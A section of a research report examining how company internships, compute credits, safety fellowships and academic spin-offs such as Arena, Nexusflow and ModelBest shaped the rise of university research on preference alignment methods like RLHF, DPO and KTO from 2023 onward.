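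Companies probably have records that could settle the matter, showing which applicants they accepted, which they narrowly rejected and what each had published before applying. If the interns and the narrowly rejected applicants later wrote similar numbers of preference papers, selection would be the better explanation. If the interns wrote many more, the internship probably made the difference, either by steering them towards the topic or by enabling work they already wanted to do.

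### Chinese companies and their students

Most of the evidence on hiring comes from American companies, but the universities that gained most in 2023 were in Asia. American hiring demand could hardly have reached Chinese students through joint papers. Among the 20 institutions with the most language-model papers, Movva and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 joint publications for each pair of Chinese institutions, 6.2 for each American pair and 1.1 for each pair with one institution from each country. These averages exclude Microsoft, the only institution that worked extensively with both American and Chinese institutions. If companies drove preference research at Tsinghua or Zhejiang, they were mostly Chinese companies.

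Chinese AI companies involve students far more deeply than American ones do. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and reported in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that a large proportion of the core contributors at all of them were active students. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer internships, although Anthropic has a separate fellowship for safety research. Google did, but students worried about ending up "siloed and away from anything real". If that was also true in 2023, the American companies with the most RLHF expertise had little direct influence on students through internships, and joint papers came mainly from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

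Interconnected (2026), a newsletter whose writer joined the same trip, adds that Chinese internships last one or even two years. Companies treat the students as full-time employees, with full access to data, computers and internal systems. Professors agree because no university has enough computing power for their best students' ideas, and because the companies let students publish jointly with their universities. The newsletter's example is a paper by the start-up Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University on running models more efficiently.

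As the professor sees it, that arrangement enables the student, who already has ideas and lacks only the machines. But the companies told the visitors that they valued raw ability and fresh thinking over a record in related research. An employer that doesn't select for a topic has to supply one, or at least a range of acceptable ones, so these internships probably steer students' choice of topic more than Meta's do. A student who spends two years of a doctorate inside a company would find it hard to write a thesis the company had no use for.

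Both accounts describe 2026 and come from visitors who spoke mainly to company staff. Even so, they give reason not to assume that Asian universities rose without company involvement. Movva and colleagues relied on email addresses, so a student who worked full-time at a company but gave only a university address would have counted as purely academic. This did not affect the Alibaba paper, because its other authors used company addresses.

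### How the share of joint papers changed

If internships and other collaborations had become a more important cause of university research after ChatGPT, joint papers should have made up a growing share of it. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) provides the counts to check this for AI as a whole. It covers about 127,000 preprints posted from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category of the main computer science preprint server. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each paper by its authors' affiliations, with email addresses as a backup, and was right for 93 of 100 papers that Maganur and Kejriwal checked by hand.

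Dividing the joint papers by all papers with a university author gives the share that matters here:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-only papers | 5,241 | 6,358 | 9,784 | 15,027 | 18,335 |
| Joint papers | 2,528 | 3,186 | 4,623 | 6,412 | 7,441 |
| Joint share | 33% | 33% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| Joint share, corrected | 29% | 29% | 27% | 28% | 30% |

The correction deals with papers whose affiliations the software could not identify, more than a third of the total in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of these from each year and divided up the rest in the same proportions. Because the samples are small, the true share for 2025 could easily be anywhere from 25% to 35%. The apparent fall in the raw figures and the slight rise in the corrected ones are therefore both too small to interpret, though the data do rule out a large change.

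After correction for unknown affiliations, the number of joint papers more than tripled, from 3,985 in 2022 to 12,380 in 2025. This growth explains why Houssard, reviewing earlier studies, wrote that the output of joint papers was growing significantly. The joint share stayed flat because university-only papers also tripled. Universities added about 27,000 papers to their yearly output, and about 31% of these had a company co-author. If all the growth had come from joint papers, their share would have reached 77%.

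Maganur and Kejriwal use a different measure, which allows for the fact that larger teams are more likely to include someone from a company. They calculate how many joint papers there would be if authors formed teams at random. When every author is either academic or from a company, the chance that a team of $k$ people includes both is

$$P(k) = 1 - p_A^{\,k} - p_I^{\,k}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_I$ are the proportions of academic and company authors. Their counts imply that about 72% of authors were academic. A team of five would then have an 81% chance of being mixed. The Normalized Collaboration Index divides the actual proportion of joint papers by the expected one, and it stayed between about 0.23 and 0.37, or 0.33 and 0.47 after correction.

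They see this as a sign that the generative AI boom may be reinforcing the divide between companies and universities. The low level of collaboration is not surprising, because people mostly write papers with colleagues in the same building. The lack of change is more informative. In language technology, the area closest to preference alignment, the index showed no trend over the period, so collaboration did not intensify there after ChatGPT.

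These counts cover AI in general, and no one has published the share of preference papers that were joint. That share could be higher, because companies had a particular interest in the subject. But in the same data, the joint share differed only modestly between neighboring fields, at 23% of papers in language technology and 20% in machine learning. If preference alignment was typical, company involvement would directly explain about three papers in ten, even on the extreme assumption that every additional joint paper existed only because of a company.

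Internships can also affect papers that have no company author. At ACL 2022, about three-quarters of students with information online had held an internship or company scholarship, but only between a fifth and just under half of papers at such conferences had a company author, depending on the conference and which companies are counted. Many university-only papers must therefore have come from former interns. For example, one chapter of Korbak's thesis argues that RLHF is best understood as a form of Bayesian inference, an idea closely related to those in the internship papers. Korbak proposed the work and wrote it with two people from outside the Naver group. A count of joint papers would not include that chapter among Naver's collaborations, although it might not have been written without the internship.

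## Whether company compute and credits came with a topic attached

A student who never worked at a company could still depend on one for computing power. Cloud providers and AI developers gave academics credits for rented processors or for their own models, and from 2025 some also paid stipends. A company could influence research by naming a subject in its call for proposals or by choosing among the applicants. It could also do so less visibly through the tools it supplied, because credits for a company's chatbot are no use for an experiment that needs a model's weights. The programs ranged from credits for nearly any purpose to fellowships in which company staff led the projects.

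### How the shortage of computing affected academics

Academics needed help getting compute. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) compared the hardware used for papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Teams with a company author reported machines about five times as powerful as those of other teams. Of the 23 models from 2022 with over a billion parameters, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

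To find out whether this affected what academics studied, Besiroglu and colleagues counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the top 25 subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in such terms was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. In language modeling, the fall was 2.76%. If academics without company co-authors had written 60% of the papers on a subject, a 1.73% fall would leave them with 58% or 59%, so it would take a very large increase in computing to push academics out of a subject.

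The terms are a crude measure of computing, and a fall in purely academic papers doesn't necessarily mean that academics left the subject. Some may have started working with a company that had better machines, so their papers would count as joint instead of academic. The data also end before ChatGPT's release.

Even so, Besiroglu and colleagues describe two responses that fit the surge in preference alignment well. Academics were moving towards research that needed less computing and towards research on models that companies had trained and released, and a DPO experiment on a downloaded model fits both descriptions. The shortage of computing may therefore have done more than any grant to make DPO popular at universities. If so, companies would be partly responsible for DPO's popularity because they owned most of the machines, but their need for RLHF staff would have had little to do with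 it.

Academics had worried about this kind of dependence for years. In 2019, *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* put the cost of training a model like BERT on rented processors at tens of thousands of dollars. It said that few faculty, if any, could use computing on that scale "without aligning with a company". But that estimate was for training a model from scratch, and post-training an existing one is much cheaper.

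### Credits for nearly any subject

Google's cloud credits for Stanford researchers come with few limits on topic. Stanford HAI's *Google Cloud Credit Grants* offers them up to $100,000 in credits for a year, more than Google generally offers through its higher education programs. Students can apply if a faculty mentor endorses the proposal. Google provides the credits, but Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, chooses the recipients. It considers how exciting a project is, whether it would bring disciplines together, how much it needs the cloud, and whether it fits the institute's three interests: the effects of AI on people, AI that extends human abilities, and AI inspired by human intelligence. A proposal on reward models, or on almost any other AI topic, could fit these interests.

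The conditions are more specific about the platform than about the research. The institute prefers projects that make distinctive use of Google Cloud, such as those that need many machines for a short time or high-end processors that are hard to find elsewhere. Recipients must report how they used the credits and what they published. Google's most obvious gain is that researchers learn to use its cloud, which doesn't depend on what they study.

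Other companies gave computing to whole institutions or to public schemes. In January 2024 Microsoft promised $20 million in credits to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a public scheme to widen American researchers' access to computing, as TechPowerUp (2024) reported. OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) announced $50 million in grants, computing and model access for 13 universities, a children's hospital and a public library, or about $3.3 million each if split equally. OpenAI's examples include finding diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, transcribing old books at Oxford and teaching students to use AI. The example closest to preference alignment is a project at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital that aims partly to align AI with human values in medical decisions. But MIT's students and faculty could use the money to train and fine-tune their own models, so a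 student there could have spent it on DPO.

In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* says the company's strategy is "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention", but the company does decide what kind of access to give. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* values the offer at about $200 a month for a year and points out that it leaves out the models' weights and training data, which researchers who study AI have mainly asked for. A student can use ChatGPT to write the code for a DPO experiment, but can't download ChatGPT and run the experiment on it. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding weights helps prevent misuse.

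### Credits for stated themes

OpenAI was already subsidizing outside research on chosen topics before ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) invited applications from people working on topics of particular interest to the company, "such as bias and misuse", but did not mention preferences as an example.

OpenAI lists seven areas of interest, including alignment, fairness, misuse and robustness, in the call for its Researcher Access Program, which gives up to $1,000 in credits for its models. The company says it also welcomes proposals on other questions. On alignment, it asks how to increase the extent to which a model's objective is "aligned with human preferences", for example through fine-tuning. People at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits can apply, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and the company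 particularly encourages researchers who are early in their careers or short of money.

The change from "bias and misuse" to "human preferences" may well predate ChatGPT, so it can't be treated as a sign of what OpenAI needed after the release. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* has almost the same sentence about preferences, on an undated page whose sample text for authors still refers to GPT-3. Another version of the call, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, drops the sections on interpretability and robustness and adds ones on economics, interface design and models that handle images and sound. The question about preferences is in all three documents, which suggests a lasting interest more than a sudden need.

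Microsoft offered more money and stated its preferences more prominently. Its program, Accelerate Foundation Models Research, began in April 2023 and grew to 200 projects at universities in 15 countries, according to Microsoft's *AI for all*. The open call came on August 24. *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) offered up to $20,000 in cloud credits, with access to OpenAI's models and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Applicants had less than three weeks to write a proposal.

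Boston University's *Call for Proposals*, which passed Microsoft's invitation on to the university's researchers, lists "Align AI systems with human goals and preferences" as the first of Microsoft's three themes. Microsoft suggested four questions under that theme. Only one, how to enable continual learning and adaptation "informed by human feedback", was close to RLHF. The others were about evaluating models, reducing harms such as bias, and keeping answers faithful to evidence. In November 2023 Microsoft made a similar offer, with the same theme, to American universities that serve minorities. Slides from Microsoft (2024) show that this offer added $50,000 in unrestricted funding to the $20,000 in credits. A professor could spend the unrestricted money on a student's salary or on another company's processors.

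The projects that won credits under the alignment goal varied widely. Microsoft's *AFMR Responsible AI* describes 11 of them. Alabama A&M University planned a chatbot to help researchers use public data on environmental justice. A group at the University of North Texas wanted to explain how automated systems allocate radio spectrum in wireless networks. Several groups worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. None of the descriptions mentions RLHF or DPO. The closest is Mengye Ren's proposal at New York University to study whether users can keep fine-tuning a personalized model without undoing the values it learned earlier.

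These 11 projects belong to one of nine focus areas, and preference training may be more common in another. The program's main page, Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, describes an area called Model Advancement, which covers alignment along with reasoning, robustness and interpretability. The list therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft funded little work on preferences, but it does show that an academic could win credits under the heading of human preferences without changing subject. If the heading influenced these applicants, it may have mostly affected how they worded their proposals.

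### What the credits could be used for

The choice of models may have mattered more than the wording. Microsoft let researchers fine-tune models from the GPT-3 series but only write prompts for GPT-4. To run DPO, a researcher has to calculate the probability that a model gives to each of two answers and then adjust the model's parameters. A researcher who can only prompt GPT-4 can't do that, but can test it, compare it with other models or try to break it. Credits for GPT-4 would therefore have drawn researchers towards evaluation and jailbreaks, and away from preference training. The 11 projects fit this quite well, though the people who applied may already have had those interests.

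Credits for a closed model could still help with preference training. DPO had made other parts of the work cheaper, but it still needed preference pairs, and human ones were expensive. A researcher can ask the closed model to judge which of two answers is better, then train an open model on its judgments instead. At an assumed price of one cent per comparison, OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for 100,000 comparisons, though a model's judgments are not the same as people's.

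Cloud credits can pay for the training itself. The run in *GAW-PO*, on a model with 7 billion parameters, took about 40 processor-hours. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, it costs:

$$40 \text{ hours} \times \$4 = \$160$$

| Award | Value | Runs it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, small project | $5,000 | 31 |
| Stanford HAI, medium project, or Microsoft | $20,000 | 125 |
| Stanford HAI, large project | $100,000 | 625 |

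A paper takes more than one run. Suppose Ana has invented a variant of DPO and wants to compare it with two existing methods. She uses two datasets and tries five values of $\beta$ for each method, because a method can look bad just because $\beta$ is set wrong. That takes 30 runs, or $4,800, which a small award at Stanford would just cover. Reviewers may want her to do every run three times to show that the result was not luck, which would bring the total to 90 runs, or $14,400. A $20,000 award would then leave her $5,600 for mistakes and for testing the finished models.

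Without an award, Ana could run the smaller comparison on one processor in 50 days. On her laboratory's four processors, the full set of 90 runs would take about five weeks. The award would save her time and make the paper more thorough, but she could do the research without it. She would depend on the credits much more if she tested her method on a model with 70 billion parameters. Each run would cost at least ten times as much, so the largest Stanford award would pay for about 60 runs.

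These figures are rough, but even at double the price, a modest award would have been enough for the kind of DPO paper that academics wrote in large numbers.

### Fellowships led by company staff

The safety fellowships come closest to a company assigning the research topic. Anthropic set a deadline of January 20, 2025, for its first group of fellows. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The computing money totals about $60,000, enough for about 375 runs at the price above. Applicants don't need previous experience, but they must work full time, so a doctoral student would have to put their thesis aside.

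Each fellow works on a project led by Anthropic's researchers and "aligned with our research priorities". The listed subjects include scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), defenses against hostile users, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, the inner workings of models, and the welfare of AI systems. RLHF and DPO are not on the list. Scalable oversight is related to both, because RLHF relies on people to judge which answer is better, and that gets harder as models improve.

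A fellowship can steer someone who arrives with no firm plans. It also selects for certain people: Anthropic looks for fellows who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and would be interested in working there. Anthropic says on one page that over 80% of earlier fellows produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer, and on another that over 35% joined the company. Because the fellowship was also a long job interview for these people, it would be hard to separate the influence of the compute from that of the prospective job.

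By September 2026 Anthropic was recruiting in fields besides safety. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the systems that run machine learning. Anthropic's job advertisements also offered the highest salaries in those two specialties.

OpenAI later announced a similar program, the Safety Fellowship, in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It was scheduled to run from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027, with a monthly stipend, compute and mentors from the company. Its priorities include safety evaluation, robustness, privacy, oversight of AI agents and prevention of severe misuse. Social scientists and security specialists can apply as well as computer scientists. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, which would rule out work on the company's own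 post-training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* connects the growth of such programs with rising demand for safety researchers, who are still few.

If fellowships steered people in 2025 and 2026, it was mostly towards oversight, control and interpretability, which are not the topics a company would have listed if it wanted more university papers on DPO.

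### Programs that started after the surge

Most of these programs began too late to have started the surge, which Lambert could already see in new preprints from August 2023.

| Program | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's subsidized credits | By March 2022 | Topics such as bias and misuse |
| Microsoft's open call | August 2023 | Three broad themes, one naming preferences |
| Anthropic's fellowship | January 2025 (first deadline) | The company's safety priorities |
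| NextGenAI | March 2025 | Research and education that use AI |
| The Alignment Project | July 2025 | Alignment, as a government institute defines it |
| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship | April 2026 | The company's safety priorities |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | July 2026 | Science, mathematics and engineering |

Microsoft's open call is the most interesting case because its timing was almost exactly right. The company told applicants on September 22, 2023, whether they had won. An academic who already knew the methods and needed three to six months for experiments and writing would have posted a preprint between late December and March, too late to be among the first papers of the surge but early enough to be among the many DPO variants of 2024.

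A few academics had earlier access through a pilot. The announcement that followed, Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research*, gives examples that have little to do with preferences: a chatbot for English learners in South Korea, radiology report summaries, road traffic monitoring and a tool for searching astronomy papers.

The number of grants was also small. If Microsoft had divided its 200 projects equally among the nine focus areas, about 22 would have been in Model Advancement. Xue and colleagues counted more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment by 2025, so if each of the 22 projects had produced one such paper in the same year, Microsoft's credits would account for at most about a tenth of them. Some of the 22 projects were surely about reasoning or interpretability. Recipients may have written several papers each, and other academics may have copied them, but a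 single program of this size could not have produced most of the surge.

The best wider data on company funding end in 2022, just before the period this report covers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers acknowledging company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of papers, and governments and nonprofits funded 51%. The company share was slightly higher in language technology, at 11%. Gnewuch and Ruas point out that companies can also provide models, data or computing instead of money, and that authors may not think of this as funding.

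Nobody has extended the count to 2023 and 2024, so company funding could have jumped along with the number of preference papers. The data do establish that companies were a minor source of research money when ChatGPT appeared. An academic seeking a grant for work on language models had a better chance with a public or nonprofit funder.

### What companies said they wanted and what critics suspected

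Microsoft said in October 2022 that an earlier program had let universities use its language models because the largest models needed more data and computing than most academic teams could get. Evelyne Viegas, who ran research engagement at Microsoft, said that ChatGPT had first excited her and then worried her, because a lack of access outside industry "could delay important progress in academic settings". OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it needed outside research to understand its own systems.

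Those reasons are compatible with self-interest. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research*, which had a Microsoft researcher among its four authors, says that companies benefit from giving academics data and cloud computing, especially when the research suits their business goals. Abdalla and Abdalla go further, regarding technology companies as a kind of grant-making body to which academics adapt their proposals.

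In alignment research, a company's concern for safety is hard to separate from its commercial interest. OpenAI says it originally built InstructGPT to make progress on long-term alignment problems, not for commercial reasons. Customers then strongly preferred it to the base model. After that, a company could fund research on human preferences out of concern for safety and also expect a better product.

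Critics have proposed taking the decisions away from the companies. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends subsidized access to models and a program in which an independent body mediates between developers and researchers. Stanford HAI already plays a similar role for Google's credits, and the Alignment Project does so on a larger scale. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the project in July 2025 with £15 million and contributors including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The institute decides which alignment problems the call for proposals covers, so an academic who changes subject to win a grant is responding to a government's priorities, even where a company supplies some of the resources.

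Even with an independent body, a company that gives credits only for its own cloud or closed models would still influence research, because researchers would have to choose projects that work on them.

### Why enabling is the likeliest effect

Most of the credit programs probably enabled research more than they steered it. Researchers wrote their own proposals, and the calls were broad enough for almost any project on language models. The sums were large enough to turn a small DPO experiment into a thorough one. There was still some selection, since Microsoft's open call alone attracted nearly 400 proposals from 170 universities.

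Those proposals would make unusually good evidence, because applicants in September 2023 wrote down what they wanted to study before Microsoft gave them anything. As with internships, researchers would need to check what the unsuccessful applicants did next. If those who had proposed work on preferences did it anyway on a smaller scale, the credits only let the successful applicants do more, but if they dropped it, the credits determined whether such projects happened at all. The proposals could also hint that Microsoft steered some researchers towards alignment, if many applicants with no earlier papers on it proposed to study it under the company's first heading, though ChatGPT itself could have prompted that change.

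A weaker test is possible because Microsoft has since closed the program and moved on to AI agents, according to its *Agentic AI Research and Innovation*. If academics who had worked on preferences with Microsoft's credits switched to agents sooner than similar academics without them, the topic of the call probably mattered, whereas if both groups switched at the same time, they were more likely following the field.

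The most valuable computing that companies gave to universities may have been the training runs behind openly released models, whose weights anyone could use without applying for a grant or meeting a deadline. Academics can respond strongly to such releases. Besiroglu and colleagues report that after Google released BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used models of its kind more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. They suggest that companies could release models to promote research on topics that interest them. Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 could have encouraged research on preference training, though the weights were just as useful for other subjects.

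## Whether academic start-ups led the research or followed it

Researchers who start a company have a larger financial stake in their subject than those who receive compute credits or an internship, because they own part of the company. After ChatGPT's release, several researchers known for work on human preferences founded companies to sell products that grew out of their research. Most had taken up the subject before founding a company, so the company didn't lead them to it, though it may have kept them working on it.

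### How a company can change a laboratory's topics

Suppose a professor with six doctoral students starts a company that sells reward models, which two of the students already study. The professor now has less time for the laboratory and may spend most of that time on students whose results the company can use. The company may also have customer data and processors that the university lacks. If a third student drops robotics to get access to them, the company has changed that student's research topic, whereas it has only made larger experiments possible for the two who had already chosen reward models.

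Like any other employer, the company can also reduce academic research on reward models by hiring both of those students and keeping their results private.

A start-up can also affect people who have no contact with it. A student who reads that two recent graduates raised $100 million may choose a subject in the hope of doing the same. Job advertisements can have a similar effect, but a successful spin-off offers a much larger reward to far fewer people.

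### How Chatbot Arena became a company

The best-documented spin-off is Arena, which ranks chatbots by public vote. Quinn's *In The Arena* is a history of the company based on interviews with its founders, published on the website of one of Arena's investors.

Wei-Lin Chiang was in the third year of a doctorate at Berkeley when ChatGPT appeared. He had worked on computer systems, including using reinforcement learning to optimize databases, and wondered how he could do research relevant to ChatGPT. Over about four months, he and other students built a chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's LLaMA model on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Stanford had a similar chatbot, and the Berkeley students wanted to prove that theirs was better. They first had ChatGPT judge the answers, but decided this was not rigorous enough and turned to human judges.

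Their site, Chatbot Arena, opened in April 2023. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. The formula gives each chatbot a single score, whereas a reward model would score individual answers. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

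Anastasios Angelopoulos, who had been studying statistical methods for making machine learning more reliable, joined after the project had begun. He recalls that the group thought it "was going to be a paper, not a company". The site ran for two years before they started the company, which supports his account, although people who sell neutral rankings have a reason to stress their academic beginnings.

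Businesses took an interest while the project was still academic. According to Zhang, in *LMArena*, the venture capital firms a16z and Lightspeed were among its sponsors, and both later invested in the company. Around spring 2024, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on the site, and traffic grew about tenfold after the model's release. Chiang took OpenAI's interest as a sign that this was more than a research project. He gave up his earlier research to work on it, while many of the other students returned to their own subjects once the paper was out. Commercial interest may therefore have influenced who kept working on the topic, even though it hadn't brought them to it.

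In September 2024 Chatbot Arena left LMSYS, the research group that had hosted it. *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) describes the group as "an incubator for new projects". The founders announced their company on April 17, 2025, according to *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They raised $100 million in seed funding the next month and began selling evaluations that September. By June 2026 the company had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

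### Whether the research came first elsewhere

| Company | Academic home | Relevant research | Start of company | Later event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Berkeley | Voting site, April 2023 | April 2025 | $3.1 billion valuation, October 2026 |
| Nexusflow | Berkeley | Theory of learning from comparisons, January 2023 | 2023; seed funding in September | Founders joined Nvidia, 2025 |
| Contextual AI | Stanford | KTO paper, February 2024 | By October 2023 | – |
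| SynthLabs | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | trlX software, before the company | Announced February 2024 | – |
| Gray Swan | Carnegie Mellon | Attacks on AI systems, for over a decade | 2024 | Raised $40 million, May 2026 |
| ModelBest | Tsinghua | UltraFeedback dataset, 2023 | August 2022 | Began preparing to list its shares, August 2026 |

Nexusflow's founders included Jiantao Jiao, a Berkeley professor, and his former doctoral student Banghua Zhu. Zhu's list of papers on Hugging Face includes one from January 2023, written with Jiao and Michael Jordan, on the mathematics of learning rewards from comparisons. It came out two months after ChatGPT, so the work had probably begun before ChatGPT's release. Founder Lodge's *Nexusflow* dates the company's $10.6 million seed round to September 29, 2023, and describes its product as an assistant for cybersecurity staff. Selling such an assistant would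 not obviously require the founders to publish research on learning from preferences.

In December 2023, Price reported in *UC Berkeley Researchers Present Starling-7B, An Open LLM* that Jiao's group had trained a chatbot with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judges. The next version, in March 2024, carried Nexusflow's name but used the same Berkeley dataset. At least one contributor, Karthik Ganesan, appears both on the Berkeley group's page and in the log of Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta*. The research evidently moved into the company with the people. Both founders later joined Nvidia, as Jiang reported in *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*.

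Zhu also co-wrote the Chatbot Arena paper. By his own account in *Banghua Zhu*, he had co-founded Nexusflow the year before. Another co-author, Ion Stoica, had helped found the software companies Databricks and Anyscale. All eleven authors gave only university addresses, so a count of company affiliations would class the paper as purely academic.

Contextual AI existed before the method it helped develop, KTO. The company was already recruiting in October 2023, when it made Lambert a verbal offer. The following February, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), from Stanford and Contextual AI, published *KTO*, which presented the method as an alternative to DPO. Kahneman–Tversky optimization is named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, rather than preference pairs.

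In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, an announcement on the company's website, Ethayarajh wrote that businesses had found it hard to align their own models. The announcement gives the example of customer conversations, where a sale marks an answer as desirable and no sale marks it as undesirable. A shop with 10,000 such conversations would have no preference pairs for DPO, because no customer saw two rival answers, but KTO could use every conversation. This is the clearest sign in any of the six cases that a commercial problem influenced a method. But the KTO paper also addresses the scientific question of whether DPO works partly because its loss reflects human biases such as loss aversion. The company may have suggested the problem, or it may have found a good use for an idea Ethayarajh already had.

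ModelBest is older than ChatGPT. It grew out of a language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University in August 2022, according to Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026). Liu Zhiyuan is an associate professor at Tsinghua and the company's chief scientist, according to Gasgoo's *ModelBest Completes New Financing Round of Hundreds of Millions of Yuan*. In 2023, researchers connected with the laboratory released UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model rather than by people. Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr-Beta, one of the models that Lambert credits with popularizing DPO. This order of events is consistent with the company leading the research, but ChatGPT came out in between and could have prompted the dataset by itself.

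The university and the company are also hardest to separate in the Tsinghua case. Baseten's *OpenBMB* describes an open-source research group associated with the laboratory and backed by ModelBest. The group is best known for MiniCPM, a family of small models that is also the company's main product line. Cheng (2024), in *ModelBest launches new AI large model*, reported on an early 2-billion-parameter version intended for cheaper commercial uses. In this case the public research did move towards what the company sold, which was efficient models for phones and cars more than preference training.

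The two remaining companies followed work their founders had already done. SynthLabs, which customizes language models for businesses, began as a project at EleutherAI (Fortune, 2024), so it is not strictly a university spin-off. Its investor M12, Microsoft's venture fund, says the founders had earlier contributed to trlX, an open software library for RLHF. Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter had spent over a decade studying how attackers make AI systems fail. Their company sells protection against such attacks, which is safety research but not preference alignment.

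Counting each laboratory's papers by topic for several years before and after its company started would better show how much its research followed the product. The count would need similar laboratories without companies for comparison, because almost everyone in the field changed topics between 2022 and 2025.

### What happened to data and code

Chiang and colleagues promised to publish their code and more than 100,000 votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues, working outside the project, could draw on 100,000 public votes with the conversations attached and another 1.9 million without them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used votes from the academic period to study whether people have become harder to please.

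By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. It now tells academics that selected projects may get access to its datasets "under appropriate agreements", so researchers need permission for at least some of the data. Angelopoulos says Arena has probably released more real conversation data than any other benchmark, which could be true even if the company keeps most of what it collects.

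Other founders kept releasing their work. Nexusflow published the second Starling model under a license that allows commercial use. SynthLabs and EleutherAI added preference training to GPT-NeoX, a widely used open framework, because a lack of software that could handle large models was holding back research. ModelBest released a new open model in February 2026, the same month it raised hundreds of millions of yuan, as CnTechPost's *AI firm ModelBest raises multi-million yuan round led by China Telecom* (2026) reported. Free models also serve as advertising for a small company. Gray Swan, by contrast, has good reason not to give rivals all of its data, because it uses more than a million records of attacks from its public competitions to train the tools it sells.

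Arena now also funds university research. Its academic program offers tenure-track professors in the United States up to $50,000 per project, and its listed subjects include learning from human preference. Arena chose seven projects for spring 2026. Lihua Lei at Stanford is studying whether the Bradley–Terry formula is adequate for RLHF when people's preferences differ. Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas at Carnegie Mellon are testing whether cheap preference optimization can be used to game Arena itself, so the company is funding some research that could reflect badly on it. The seven grants total at most $350,000. They came far too late to explain the surge, but they show how a successful spin-off can start to influence what professors who never worked for it choose to study.

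### Why the founders wanted a company

Arena's founders say they formed a company because they needed money and staff. Angelopoulos told Quinn that without one they would have been "resource-starved", unable to recruit the best people or pay for evaluation at the scale they wanted, and that the site probably wouldn't have survived. The company, then called LMArena, also said at the time that some of the team had just graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the project. It had not fully worked out how to make money.

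This is plausible for a free website with a huge audience. It applies less well to a method such as DPO, which six people could develop and give away with nothing to run afterwards. The need for a company depends on whether the research produces a service that someone has to maintain.

Gray Swan's stated aim was to turn its founders' research into products that nobody else was selling, according to Link (2026) in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. Nathan Lile of SynthLabs told M12 that he became a founder because he had grown up in a small town in North Carolina reading about Silicon Valley and wanted to be part of it. Someone with that ambition might have founded a company on whatever subject he knew best, so his case is not much evidence that the rewards of preference research drew him in.

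Nearly all of these statements come from the companies or their investors. They are reliable evidence of what the founders wanted people to believe, but may be less reliable about how much the prospect of wealth mattered.

### Conflicts of interest

Arena's main customers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, all of which want high scores on its leaderboard. A TechCrunch headline described the leaderboard as "funded by the companies it ranks". The founders promised that the ranking would never favor any provider.

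Singh and colleagues found serious problems, most of which predated the company. Between January 2024 and April 2025, a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

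Access to the votes was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the data, while 83 models with open weights shared about 30%. Developers could train on this data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

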